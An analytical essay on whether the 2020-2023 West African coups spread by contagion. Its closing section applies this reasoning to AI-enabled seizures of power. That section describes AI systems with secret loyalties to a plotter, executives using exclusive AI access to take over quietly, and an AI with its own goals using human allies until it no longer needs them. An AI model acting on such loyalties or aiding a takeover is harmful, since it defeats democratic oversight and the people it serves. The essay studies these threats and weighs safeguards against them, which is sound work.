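A local trigger doesn't rule out contagion. A massacre of soldiers may explain why officers acted in January rather than June, and a coup next door may explain why they removed the president instead of only demanding better equipment. Ben Hammou (2025), in *Coups in west Africa have four things in common*, accepts that each coup had its own trigger but thinks the timing "suggests more than coincidence", because Sudan's army acted a month after Guinea's, and Burkina Faso's three months after Sudan's.

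The dates alone are weak evidence that the coups were copied. Sudan's generals had their own deadline, because a power-sharing deal required them to hand the leadership of the ruling council to a civilian in May 2021, and they had not done so. The first coups in Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon came 383, 141, 548 and 35 days apart, with no regular delay that would suggest officers were watching a coup, preparing and then acting.

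The strongest evidence of contagion would be a coup in a stable country whose neighbors had recently had coups, because shared causes would not explain it. No such coup occurred during the wave, so the case for copying depends on what the plotters knew and said.

### Mali, the first coup

Mali's coup in August 2020 was the first in the wave, so it could not have copied any of the others. It followed a dispute over parliamentary elections. Chin and Kirkpatrick recount that the constitutional court threw out results in 31 districts that April, and President Keïta installed his own candidates. Tens of thousands protested over the summer against corruption, the handling of the insurgency and a failing economy. Regional mediators proposed a unity government, but the opposition insisted that Keïta resign.

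The officers' spokesman, Major Ismaël Wagué, denounced "political clientelism and family management of state affairs" and said the junta was not keen on power. He was speaking to Malians about Malian complaints. The plotters could have been encouraged by the coups in Zimbabwe in 2017 or Sudan in 2019, but no source cited here reports that they were.

Mali's 2020 coup leaders had a much closer model at home in the country's 2012 coup, which also began with a mutiny at the Kati camp. *A Deeper Look Into the West African Coup Wave*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in January 2023, argues that officers who had observed or joined the 2012 coup were better at holding on to power and evading foreign pressure the second time. This describes learning within one country, which fits Wilén's emphasis on how coups spread within states.

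Mali's second coup can also be explained without a foreign example. On 24 May 2021 the interim president and prime minister announced a new cabinet without Colonels Sadio Camara and Modibo Koné, two leaders of the 2020 coup who had held the defence and security ministries. Within hours, soldiers arrested the president and prime minister. Goïta complained that the two had not consulted him, and Camara soon got his ministry back.

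### Guinea and the third term

President Condé gave Guinea's officers a reason to act. He changed the constitution so that he could seek a third term, which he won in October 2020 in a flawed and violent election. More than 400 of his opponents went to prison. When Colonel Doumbouya's special forces seized Condé in September 2021, Doumbouya accused him of trampling on citizens' rights, politicising the administration and mismanaging public money. Doumbouya promised to "no longer entrust politics to one man".

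Guinea borders Mali, where Goïta had just taken power for the second time, and Guinea's officers could see how lightly the region had treated him. ECOWAS had lifted its first sanctions in October 2020, once Mali had a nominally civilian government, although the junta still held the real power. Doumbouya could have learned from this, but Chin and Kirkpatrick, who describe both coups in detail, report no contact between him and Goïta beforehand and no statement that Mali influenced his decision to seize power.

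Signs of imitation are clearer after the coup. Guinea's junta set up an unelected interim legislature called the National Transitional Council, as Mali's had done. Doumbouya was also already in power when he quoted Jerry Rawlings, who had led coups in Ghana forty years earlier.

The tactic that spread most visibly before Guinea's coup was presidents' attempts to evade term limits. Abdourahamane Idrissa, writing for the Africa Policy Research Institute, traces these attempts to President Mamadou Tandja of Niger, who extended his rule in 2009. He says Tandja inspired Condé and the presidents of Senegal, Mali, Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. If presidents copied each other and officers in each country reacted only to their own president, coups would cluster without officers copying each other.

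Tandja's example also had the opposite effect in one case. After soldiers overthrew him in early 2010, Mali's president wisely gave up the idea of staying on, according to Idrissa. The coup against Tandja therefore removed one possible reason for a coup in Mali.

### Burkina Faso and the classmates

In November 2021, militants killed 49 gendarmes and four civilians at a camp in Inata, the largest loss Burkina Faso's security forces had ever suffered. Reports then emerged that the troops there had gone without food for two weeks. Protesters called for President Kaboré to resign. He reshuffled the senior command to strengthen his support, and in December promoted Lieutenant Colonel Damiba to command the military region that included the capital.

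The mutineers of 23 January 2022 wanted more troops and training, better care for the wounded, help for bereaved families, and new military and intelligence chiefs. A government would have to stay in office to grant such demands, so at least some of the soldiers may not have set out to overthrow it. By the next evening they had detained Kaboré. Damiba's junta said Kaboré was unfit to deal with the insurgency.

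Burkina Faso also has the best-documented personal link in the wave. Damiba had studied at the École militaire in Paris with Doumbouya, who took power in Guinea less than five months before Damiba's coup. Chin and Kirkpatrick know of no direct communication between the two beforehand, but think the connection makes it plausible that Damiba drew inspiration from his classmate.

This link is weaker evidence of influence if such links are common. Suppose we start with a 30 percent chance that Guinea's coup influenced Damiba. Suppose also that we would find a personal tie in 60 percent of cases with real influence and in 40 percent of cases without it, because promising officers from French-speaking armies often attend the same courses. Finding the tie then raises the probability only to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 39 percent. If we would find a tie in only 5 percent of cases without influence, finding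 one would raise the probability to 84 percent.

The junta fell because it was failing against the insurgents. On 26 September 2022, an attack on a supply convoy in Gaskindé killed at least 27 soldiers and ten civilians. Four days later, officers led by Captain Traoré removed Damiba in a coup that, like Mali's second, was a struggle inside a junta. Traoré said that soldiers were "dying like flies" while their commanders never changed their methods.

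Mali's junta may still have influenced the quarrel. A member of Traoré's junta later said anonymously that Traoré and others had urged Damiba to work with more partners, especially Russia, and that Damiba had refused. Mali had already brought in Russian fighters. If Mali's example made these officers want an alliance with Russia, and Damiba's refusal helped turn them against him, Mali's coups made this one more likely. But the officers could have wanted Russian help without Mali's example, and their main public complaint was about the war.

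### Niger and the script

General Tchiani said he had acted to save Niger from a "gradual and inevitable demise", according to allAfrica. He blamed President Bazoum for corruption and for failing to bring security despite heavy sacrifices. Traoré and Damiba had given much the same reasons in Burkina Faso.

The explanation fitted Niger less well. Six months before the coup, FPRI reported that political violence in Niger had reached a record in 2021 but fallen in 2022, while attacks in Mali and Burkina Faso continued unabated. A general who cites a security crisis when security has recently improved may have borrowed the justification from his neighbours. He may also have thought, like many soldiers, that the improvement was too small or would not last.

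Similar speeches are poor evidence of copying because soldiers have made them for decades, and a plotter can find examples in his own country's history. *Understanding the Resurgence of Coups in West Africa*, an article in the *CODESRIA Bulletin*, points out that African coup leaders have claimed to be keeping order and preventing electoral fraud since the overthrow of Togo's president in 1963.

Idrissa thinks Niger's coup came more straightforwardly from a conspiracy than those in Mali and Burkina Faso. He mentions a rumour, not entirely speculative in his view, that it began as an attempt by the previous president, Mahamadou Issoufou, to regain power. That would help explain why the presidential guard defended the government in March 2021, when Issoufou was still in office, but overthrew Bazoum in 2023, since it would have been serving Issoufou both times. If the coup spread by contagion,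 the guard changed sides because it had seen coups succeed in Guinea and Burkina Faso in the meantime. No public evidence so far settles which explanation is right.

The stronger evidence of copying is what Niger's officers did after taking power. Idrissa writes that coup leaders used to serve as interim heads of state while civilians organised a return to elections. Mali's officers began that way in 2020 but abandoned the practice with their second coup. Through trial and error, they developed a blueprint for entrenched military rule, which Traoré followed in 2022 and Tchiani in 2023. If Tchiani had this blueprint in mind before he acted, it made a coup more attractive to him, but if he adopted it afterwards, Mali's example shaped his government without causing his coup.

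### Whether Gabon fits

Gabon's officers acted less than an hour after Ali Bongo was declared the winner of another term, in an election that the opposition called fraudulent, according to Modern Ghana. His family had ruled for 55 years. The election result therefore explains the coup's timing to within an hour, far more precisely than Niger's coup, which at best explains the month.

A coincidence like this is not especially unlikely. Four successful coups took place in other French-speaking countries in the two years before Gabon's. If their dates had been random, the chance of at least one falling in the 35 days before Gabon's election result would have been 1 − (1 − 35/730)⁴, or about 18 percent.

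Niger's coup could still have influenced Gabon's. By late August the officers in Gabon had watched Tchiani withstand sanctions and threats of invasion for five weeks. In allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell argue that plotters learn from pictures of cheering crowds, like those in Niger, that a takeover can win public support. Niger's coup in July might have emboldened an officer who had long considered acting after Gabon's election. But the two countries' officers had different grievances and faced different outside powers, and Oligui Nguema did not adopt the hostility to the West that Niger's junta shared with its neighbours.

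### Conditions the five countries shared

Singh attributes the coups of 2021 and early 2022 to a recent history of successful coups, low economic development, and regimes between democracy and dictatorship. Other researchers add insurgency and powerful elite units. The five countries do not share all of these conditions.

| Condition before the first coup of the wave | Mali | Guinea | Burkina Faso | Niger | Gabon |
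|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last successful coup | 2012 | 2008 | 2014 or 2015 | 2010 | None in decades, but a failed attempt in 2019 |
| Among the poorest countries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elections, but weak or manipulated institutions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jihadist insurgency | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Elite unit or guard at the centre of the coup | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

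A country's past coups are the best predictor of another. According to Chin and Kirkpatrick, African countries with no coup attempt from 2020 to 2022 had gone an average of 27 years since their last one, while those that did have an attempt had gone only seven. Soldiers in most of the affected countries had seen a coup succeed at home during their careers.

Poorer countries were also more likely to have coup attempts. Nearly 15 percent of countries with an income below $6,000 a person had an attempt in those three years, and no country above that line did. Average income was about $2,750 in the African countries that had attempts and $5,400 in those that did not. But poverty alone doesn't explain the timing, because poor countries were also poor in 2018, when Africa had no attempts.

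Explanations based on the condition of regimes have the same limitation. Harsch (2025), in *African Coups and the Limits of Electoralism*, treats the weaknesses of Africa's democracies as a major factor that made coups easier. *The Truth About Africa's Coups* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2024) also stresses decaying institutions and elections that did not improve people's lives, but sees the coups as outcomes of each country's own history. Such weaknesses help explain why crowds welcomed the soldiers. But they are also common in countries where soldiers did not attempt coups, and Chin and Kirkpatrick note that democracy has declined worldwide, while coups returned mainly to Africa.

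These conditions change slowly, so they don't explain the timing. The pandemic was a sudden shock that could explain it. Chin and Kirkpatrick found little evidence that it directly triggered any of the coups, though it may have weakened governments that were already unpopular. In 2020 it caused Africa's worst recession in half a century, and protesters in Mali complained about lockdowns and lost jobs. But the pandemic struck every region, so it can't by itself explain why almost all the coups were in Africa.

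### The dispute over insurgency

Worsening war is the best remaining explanation for the timing in the Sahel, but Singh rejects it. He thinks that of the successful coups from February 2021 to February 2022, only the one in Burkina Faso clearly came from soldiers' anger over how the government was fighting insurgents. Guinea had no insurgency. In Chad, Mali and Sudan, the men who took power already belonged to the ruling group and wanted to preserve it.

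His other argument is about timing. By his figures, insurgent violence in the Sahel was worst in 2015, when it killed at least 10,000 people, more than twice as many as in 2020. Yet he counts only one coup attempt in the region from 2015 to 2020, a failed one in Burkina Faso that he attributes to army infighting.

Singh's one-year window favours his conclusion. It leaves out Mali's coup of August 2020, which some analysts trace partly to frustration with Keïta's handling of the war, and Burkina Faso's of September 2022, whose leaders gave the war as almost their only reason. If we include these, the war contributed to at least three of the seven successful coups in the five countries, and to four if we believe Tchiani.

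A regional death toll can also hide what was happening in each country. Chin and Kirkpatrick looked at monthly violence in the eight African countries with coup attempts from 2020 to 2022. Violence was clearly rising before the attempts in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, but was absent or declining in four of the eight. They also reply that a war need not cause a coup at once, because soldiers may tolerate losses for several years before turning on a government that keeps losing.

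Insurgency is therefore a convincing shared cause of the coups in Mali and Burkina Faso. It spread across their border and would have produced coups close together even without any copying. It can't explain the coups in Guinea or Gabon. Niger did face an insurgency, but it may have served mainly as a justification for the coup there.

### The dispute over elite forces

Western armies had trained many of the recent coup leaders. Some of Guinea's plotters left in the middle of a course with American special forces and drove four hours to the capital to overthrow the president. An influential 2017 study by Jesse Dillon Savage and Jonathan Caverley linked two American education programmes to coups. Singh relies instead on the newer, broader research mentioned above, which found no general link.

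In *African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap*, Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes (2026) blame the structure of the aid rather than the content of the courses. Governments facing jihadists build small, fast units, and foreign partners equip them while neglecting defence ministries, promotion systems and civilian oversight. These elite units do the hardest fighting and take the most casualties. They become close-knit and well armed, and begin to see themselves as the state's real protectors. They can then act against a government they no longer respect.

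Singh's main objection does not refute this argument, because a study that counts how many soldiers a country sent on courses could find no effect even if concentrating weapons and prestige in one unit were dangerous. *Security Assistance and the Crisis of the Liberal International Order* makes the similar but more cautious argument that extensive assistance can shift power between armed forces and between soldiers and civilians. It does not claim a direct causal link between assistance and coups.

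*African Coups and the Elite-Forces Trap* relies on a list of cases as evidence. Its argument fits Guinea well, since the government had promoted and publicly celebrated the special forces that overthrew it. The argument also fits Benin's failed coup of December 2025, in which members of the Special Forces Group seized the television station and took senior officers hostage.

Mali only partly fits the pattern. Goïta commanded a special forces battalion, but the four officers who appeared with him came from the Kati camp, the military academy, the air force and the National Guard. Closeness to the president may matter more than counterterrorism training. Niger's coup came from the presidential guard, a kind of unit that rulers keep for their own protection whether or not they face terrorists. Gabon, which the essay does not discuss, had no jihadist insurgency, yet the commander of its Republican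 Guard took power.

Trenkov-Wermuth and Noyes also look only at countries where elite soldiers attempted coups. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare these countries with others that built similar units but had no attempt, and account for the war that led governments to build the units. Benin fits poorly with the part of the argument about Washington, because it received less American security aid than some of its neighbours.

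If the argument is right, elite forces were a shared cause of the coups, since each government independently created the danger it faced. These forces could also have helped coups spread from one country to another. Goïta and Damiba both took part in Flintlock, the annual American-led exercise for African special forces, and officers from such units may know each other and compare their prospects. No source cited here shows that the two men discussed coups.

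### Neighbours whose governments survived

Any explanation also has to account for the countries that had no successful coup. In 2020, ECOWAS had fourteen members besides Mali. By the end of 2023, soldiers had taken power in three of them, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, all of which border Mali. Of the other eleven, only Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal border Mali. If three of the fourteen countries were picked at random, the chance that all three would border Mali is about 3 percent.

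That looks like contagion across borders, but past coups predict the same countries slightly better. Four of the fourteen had a successful coup in the fifteen years before 2020: Guinea, Niger, Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau. The first three had successful coups in the wave, and Guinea-Bissau, which does not border Mali, had a failed attempt in February 2022. Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal, which do border Mali, had no successful coup in those fifteen years or in the wave. Mauritania fits neither pattern, because it borders Mali and had coups in 2005 and 2008, but its government survived the wave.

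More detailed comparisons also favour domestic explanations. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire and Condé of Guinea, both neighbours of Mali, stretched the rules to win third terms in 2020. Only Condé was overthrown, so Mali's example and a disputed third term were not enough to bring down a president. In Senegal, voters had removed a president who sought a third term in 2012. Officers have less of an opening for a coup where people can vote such a leader out.

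Idrissa considers Togo very similar to Gabon before Gabon's coup. In both countries a son had succeeded his father and kept power behind formally democratic institutions. Togo borders Burkina Faso and in 2023 belonged to the same regional bloc as Mali, Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger, so its officers had more reason than Gabon's to pay attention to the coups in those four countries. Yet the coup happened in Gabon, the opposite of what the two countries' locations would suggest. This one pair can't disprove contagion, which may have raised the risk in both countries.

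An insurgency does not always lead to a coup, as in Nigeria. According to FPRI, Boko Haram's attacks since about 2011 had killed thousands and displaced up to two million people, and the country had already had five coups. But after the return to civilian rule in 1999, President Olusegun Obasanjo retired every soldier who had held political office, which removed the officers with the most experience of government.

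Such explanations are easy to construct for a country that has not yet had a coup. In January 2023, FPRI also praised Niger as a "ray of hope" that military success and democracy could go together, but Tchiani took power that July. Benin, too, looked like one of the region's more secure democracies until late 2025. The electoral commission then disqualified the leading opposition candidate, parliament lengthened the presidential term from five to seven years, and soldiers attempted a coup within weeks.

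Outsiders had openly promoted military rule in Benin. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *When the army comes knocking* describes Beninese media as increasingly full of propaganda glorifying the Sahel's juntas. The French research institute IRIS adds that Niger's junta had spent months trying to delegitimise President Talon, and that its leader, Tchiani, accused him of hosting French bases meant to overthrow Niger's government. A successful coup would have given Niger an ally. The evidence of foreign encouragement is stronger here than for most of the earlier coups, but it does not show that the propaganda influenced the plotters, who complained about corruption and the neglect of soldiers at the front.

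### A judgement for each country

To show that officers copied a coup, we would need evidence from before they acted that an earlier coup abroad had influenced their decision or its timing. Copying is plausible if an earlier coup gave them a specific lesson, contact or expected benefit, even without proof that this influenced them. If the only evidence is a similar date or speech, the claim that they copied it is unsupported.

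| Country | Main domestic trigger | Best evidence of foreign influence | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 | Disputed elections, mass protest and a failing war | None, and a clear model in Mali's own coup of 2012 | Unsupported |
| Guinea, 2021 | Condé's third term | Mild treatment of Mali's junta next door | Plausible, on thin evidence |
| Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Losses and shortages at the front | Damiba had studied with Doumbouya | Plausible |
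| Niger, 2023 | Disputed, possibly a palace conspiracy | Friendly juntas next door and Mali's blueprint for staying in power | Plausible |
| Gabon, 2023 | The announcement of Bongo's victory | The coup in Niger five weeks earlier | Unsupported |

No one has shown copying in any of the five countries. Singh argues convincingly that plotters in Mali and Burkina Faso didn't need foreign proof that a coup could succeed. But his essay appeared in October 2022, before the coup in Niger, where officers had the most to gain from the coups around them. Idrissa's view that the five coups "do not form a trend" fits their causes, which ranged from a lost war to a stolen election. But his own account of Mali's blueprint describes a real connection between three of the juntas.

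That connection is also the strongest part of Ben Hammou's case. He argues that coup leaders learn from each other how to entrench themselves, deflect foreign pressure and justify their rule, and the later juntas visibly did so. His further claim, that successful coups encouraged new ones, remains possible for Guinea, Burkina Faso and Niger. New evidence could change the judgement most for Niger. Even one dated message showing that Tchiani or his allies sought assurances from Bamako or Ouagadougou before 26 July 2023 would be stronger evidence of contagion than the whole sequence of coups.

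## Whether one seizure of power with AI could encourage others

A coup leader needs some soldiers to follow him and the rest of the army not to fight. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove both requirements. A small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy. If that happened once, other people who controlled similar AI might be tempted to try it too.

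### What an insider seizure of AI power would be

In an insider seizure of AI power, people inside an AI developer or a government use their control of advanced AI to take power illegitimately. Forethought, a research organisation that studies AI strategy, thinks the people most likely to try this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI. It describes three ways AI could help them.

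| Source of danger | What changes | Who could best exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | AI systems replace soldiers or officials and openly obey one leader | Heads of state and military commanders |
| Secret loyalty | AI systems appear to serve an institution but work for someone else | Leaders of AI projects |
| Exclusive access | A few people have far better AI for strategy, persuasion, weapons research and hacking than anyone else | Company executives and senior officials |

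According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), very few people could seize power with AI, whereas traditional coups need many human conspirators. The plotters would not have to automate a whole army. In the earlier example of ten commanders, the coup collapsed after three had joined. If machines that obeyed the plotters replaced the fourth commander's troops, the fifth commander would see four units on the plotters' side and join, and the rest would follow.

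*Extreme power concentration*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, uses Singh's theory to explain why this threatens democracies in particular. Democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, professional norms and the number of people who can block a decision. These work only if a plotter needs many people to cooperate. So a long history without coups, which predicted safety fairly well during the African wave, might be much less reassuring.

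Most of these scenarios also would not count as coups in the statistics, because Powell and Thyne's definition excludes a company's chief executive, a president who uses AI to extend his own power, and anyone who takes control in secret.

Forethought's scenarios require AI much more capable than the systems of April 2025, and some also require governments and armies to have given it important work. Systems have improved since. The AI company Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* (2026) argues that Mythos reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, but replacing a government would take much more than disrupting it.

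### What has been written about imitation

No work cited here examines whether one AI-enabled coup would make another more likely. The closest is a fictional scenario in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which a robotics company launches an unauthorised attack on a foreign country and then a covert cyberattack on its own government. The government responds with military force. Robotics companies elsewhere see this as a "terrifying precedent", and many go to war with their own governments.

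In that story, companies react to a crackdown rather than copy a successful seizure of power. The rest of this discussion is therefore an inference from research on coups, and the probabilities in its examples are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

### Whether anyone would notice

A seizure of power can encourage others only if they know about it. Military plotters broadcast their victory to win over undecided commanders. A ruler with enough obedient machines has less need to persuade anyone, so he could keep his takeover quiet for longer.

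AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* says it is all too plausible that a CEO could in effect become the world's dictator. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with Hadshar, power could become extremely concentrated without a coup or any dramatic end to democracy. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a fictional case in which company executives supply the AI systems that advise a powerful government council. The executives could seize the council openly, but they instead get what they want by shaping the advice it receives.

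A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubts that subtle manipulation would be enough for such a takeover and guesses, with low confidence, that it would multiply the odds by no more than ten. For example, if the chance were one in a thousand without manipulation, manipulation would raise it to at most about one in a hundred.

Nobody could copy a seizure of power that stayed hidden, although several groups might independently attempt one. One of Forethought's scenarios instead ends with an open seizure, in which combat robots surround the White House while the head of a national AI project declares himself head of state. The world would know within hours that he had taken power, but might not learn for years how he had gained control of the robots.

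### What a first success would teach

Foreign examples matter most to plotters who have few precedents at home. Nobody has yet seized a country with AI, so a first success could greatly change people's estimates of whether such an attempt would work.

Suppose an executive thinks he has a 10 percent chance of seizing power with AI, and gives this guess only as much weight as one observed case. He then sees someone succeed elsewhere, and counts it as half a case because his own AI and government are different. His estimate rises from 10 percent to (0.1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or 40 percent. An attempt was worthwhile before only if he stood to gain more than nine times what he could lose, but now it is worthwhile if he stands to gain more than one and a half times as much.

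Singh's argument that plotters in Mali and Sudan had plenty of examples at home does not apply to a seizure of power with AI. Neither does Miller and colleagues' argument that officers already know how to use force, because an executive has no training in seizing power. In this respect he is more like the protesters who seem to learn from movements abroad. But Miller and colleagues also argue that a handful of plotters can talk to each other and do not need a foreign event as a signal for when to act, and that argument still applies.

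The size of the increase also depends on how similar the two cases are. If the executive counts the foreign success as only a tenth of a case, his estimate rises to 18 percent instead of 40. He would have good reason to discount it if the first group had exploited a weakness that his own government did not share or had since fixed.

People might also learn something about AI itself from a successful coup. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the Forethought report, argues that a successful coup would show that AI could take over a country and then hand power to the human who gave the order. This would suggest that its developers had made it pursue the goals they intended. In the same discussion on the Alignment Forum, a reply to the post points out that an AI with other goals might keep using its human allies until it no longer needed them.

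An imitator might ignore that warning and take the first ruler's survival as proof that his own AI would obey him. He would also have to trust the AI with a great deal of power when few people were left to restrain it. One successful seizure of power could therefore encourage attempts that end with nobody in control of the AI.

### Whether imitators would have comparable AI

People who wanted to copy an AI-enabled coup might not have the necessary AI, whereas officers in Niger already had soldiers and rifles when they heard about Mali's coup.

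In April 2025, Forethought estimated that groups with fewer resources could often match the best AI systems a year or two later. The cost of developing a leading system was growing 2.5-fold a year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling threefold a year. A follower with 1/*k* of the leader's computing power needs ln *k*/ln 3 years to match what the leader can do today if that power stays fixed, or ln *k*/ln 7.5 years if that power grows 2.5-fold a year.

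| Follower's computing power | Years to match today's leader with no growth | Years with growth of 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the leader's | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One tenth | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| One hundredth | 4.2 | 2.3 |

These figures are rough, and the trends behind them may have changed since April 2025. Forethought also gives reasons why followers might catch up faster. Someone could steal a leading model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 suggested that developers could get close to the frontier with relatively little computing power. More than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Developers also publish some models for anyone to download, but *Extreme power concentration* notes that running AI on a large scale still depends on hardware from a few companies.

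The same delay could matter much more once AI automates AI research. Davidson estimated a 40 percent chance that the first four months of full automation would bring as much progress as three ordinary years. In that case, a developer four months behind would be like one that had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, when its rival had ChatGPT.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how a small lead can widen even when every developer follows the same path. Suppose the leader's capability, on some numerical scale, doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, and so on. After *t* months it is 24/(24 − *t*) times its starting level. A rival four months behind is at 24/(28 − *t*), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (28 − *t*)/(24 − *t*), which is 1.2 at the start, 1.7 after 18 months and 5 after 23 months. Growth could not continue like this forever, but if it slowed only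 after the gap had become large, the rival might be too late to imitate the leader.

However, imitators would only need better AI than the people trying to stop them, not AI as good as the leader's. Forethought accepts that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everybody had the same capabilities. As AI spreads, it gives would-be plotters the means to act but also helps governments detect and resist them, so the danger is greatest where plotters obtain it first.

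A comment on *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* suggests that the most exposed countries might be those with weak civilian control of the military, digital services that depend on a few vulnerable points, and weak governments that have no relationship with the leading AI developers. AI could therefore add to the danger in countries already prone to ordinary coups.

If a new AI system became available to plotters in several such countries at once, their attempts might cluster even if none of them knew about the others. AI would then be a shared cause, much as insurgency was in Mali and Burkina Faso.

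### What the first winner and other governments would do

The winner of an AI-enabled coup might be able to stop its imitators, whereas Mali's junta could not disarm the presidential guard in Niger. Forethought suggests that a leading AI project could extend its advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work. If its leaders also controlled the state, they could presumably take over rival developers in the same country.

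Whether people who seized power with AI could stop imitators abroad would depend on how far ahead their country was in AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that if one country were far ahead, its new rulers could soon end the international race, and that their willingness to seize power at home suggests they would be prepared to do so. The commenter accepts that this argument fails if the race is close. 80,000 Hours also cautions that even the most powerful government does not make all the world's important decisions, so those who seized one state might still be far from controlling others.

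Foreign penalties might do little to make seizing power with AI less rewarding. Forethought thinks a leader who did this could replace even his closest allies with loyal AI and perhaps stay in power indefinitely. That would make his position more attractive than that of a military junta, whose hold on power is uncertain. But a ruler that powerful might also be able to prevent anyone from following his example.

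Other governments would probably react before many imitators were ready. They could require several people to approve important orders to military AI, inspect systems for secret loyalties, and buy from several independent developers. This last precaution is similar to counterbalancing, because a plotter who controlled one developer's systems would still face the others' systems. As in the inspection game, these precautions could reduce the number of attempts, but only if governments adjusted quickly. A government that had already automated much of its army might need months to inspect or replace the machines.

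AI companies might also resist new controls. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that they will gain political power and lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. It says they might use their own AI to influence public opinion. A visible coup by one company would make their lobbying harder, though perhaps not in countries that relied on other companies for their defence.

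Some precautions could make another coup easier. A frightened government might combine its country's AI developers into a single project to monitor them more closely. Forethought warns that such a project would leave nobody outside it with the expertise to check its systems, and that the army and government would depend on one supplier. If a later plotter exploited this, the first coup would have helped cause the second even if he never thought of copying it.

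### Fear of a rival

An executive might also attempt a coup because he expects a rival to attempt one, even if he has no wish to rule and has learned nothing that makes him more confident of success.

Suppose he thinks there is a probability *q* that a rival will take power if he does not, and that he would lose *F* if this happened. A successful attempt of his own would remove the danger, but a failed one would leave it in place. With the same gain *G* and loss *L* as before, an attempt is worth making if

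*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L* + *qF*).

If *G*, *L* and *F* are equal, he needs a 50 percent chance of success when he does not fear a rival, and a 43 percent chance when he thinks a rival is 30 percent likely to succeed. If he expects a rival's rule to be permanent, *F* may be much larger. When *F* is three times *L*, the same 30 percent risk lowers his threshold to 34 percent.

This motive does not depend on the first attempt succeeding. A failed attempt should make others less confident, but it also shows them that somebody was willing to try. Even a false rumour could convince them of that. The resulting attempt would be contagion, because the earlier event made it more likely, but it would not be imitation.

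*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar problem between states, in which one country might consider a preventive war because it fears what another will do with powerful AI. It looks for ways a government could reassure its rivals. Developers would find it hard to reassure each other if neither could inspect the other's most advanced systems. But fear does not have to lead to a race to seize power. 80,000 Hours points out that most powerful people would lose if a rival took control, which gives them a reason to support checks on everyone.

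### Which observations would matter

A first visible success would probably persuade some ambitious people that they could use AI to take over a country, but it is less likely that many of them could act on that belief. Suppose ten groups are capable of an attempt, and each has a 1 percent chance of making one in a given year. If one group succeeds and the annual chance for each of the other nine triples to 3 percent for two years, the expected number of additional attempts is 9 × 0.02 × 2, or 0.36, so most successes would inspire no additional attempt even with contagion this strong.

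The figure would be lower still if the first winner or alarmed governments stopped some of the nine, and higher if AI spread to many more groups. Even one copied seizure could do enormous harm. Copying seems most likely when the first winner has a small lead and would-be imitators can use AI that their governments have not kept up with.

The weak statistical evidence for coup contagion should somewhat lower expectations that one seizure of power with AI would encourage others. It should lower them less than it would for another military coup, because the first imitators of an AI seizure would have no examples in their own country. Some useful evidence could appear before anyone used AI to seize a country, for example after a public case in which an insider tried to misuse a developer's AI.

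| What to observe | Would support stronger contagion | Would support weaker contagion |
|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced AI | Several independent groups have it before their governments do | One group is far ahead, or governments have AI as good as the developers' |
| Behaviour after a publicised attempt | Insiders elsewhere seek unmonitored access or weaken safeguards | Developers and governments quickly tighten controls |
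| Plotters' messages | They discuss the earlier attempt, or fear of a rival, before they act | They began planning earlier and discuss only their own situation |
| Timing of further attempts | They follow news of a success, even without a new AI system | They follow the release of a new system, whether or not anyone has succeeded |
| Fate of the first group | It keeps power, but others remain free to act | It fails, or wins and blocks its rivals |

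### How to treat a failed attempt

Someone may well try to seize power with AI and fail before anyone succeeds. Failed military coups have had little measurable effect on plotters in other countries, so a failed attempt alone might not deter anyone.

In the executive's case, one failure elsewhere would lower his estimated chance of success from 10 to about 7 percent and raise the gain he needs from nine to fourteen times his possible loss. If he also learned that the plotters were punished twice as severely as he had expected, he would need a gain 28 times his original estimate of that loss. Neither fact would affect him if the developer dismissed the plotters without ever reporting the attempt.

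An AI developer that uncovers a coup plot has reason to keep it quiet. In April 2025, Forethought noted that companies did not even have to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. Forethought recommends legal protection for whistleblowers, records of how staff use AI, and AI systems that alert independent outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup.

Exposing a failed AI-enabled coup also carries risks that exposing a military coup does not. A detailed account might help the next plotter avoid the same mistakes. Governments could publish who made the attempt, how it ended and what the penalty was, but give the technical details only to auditors and the people who secure other systems. They should inspect rival developers at the time of publication, because news of the attempt might frighten those developers into trying to seize power first.

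Governments may find it hardest to punish people whose company they need. Western governments needed Chad's army when its officers escaped penalties in 2021. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that governments could come to depend on advanced AI for critical strategic operations. A government that relied on a single developer might likewise hesitate to prosecute its leaders, and executives elsewhere would notice. A government with several suppliers could remove the plotters without disabling its own defences.
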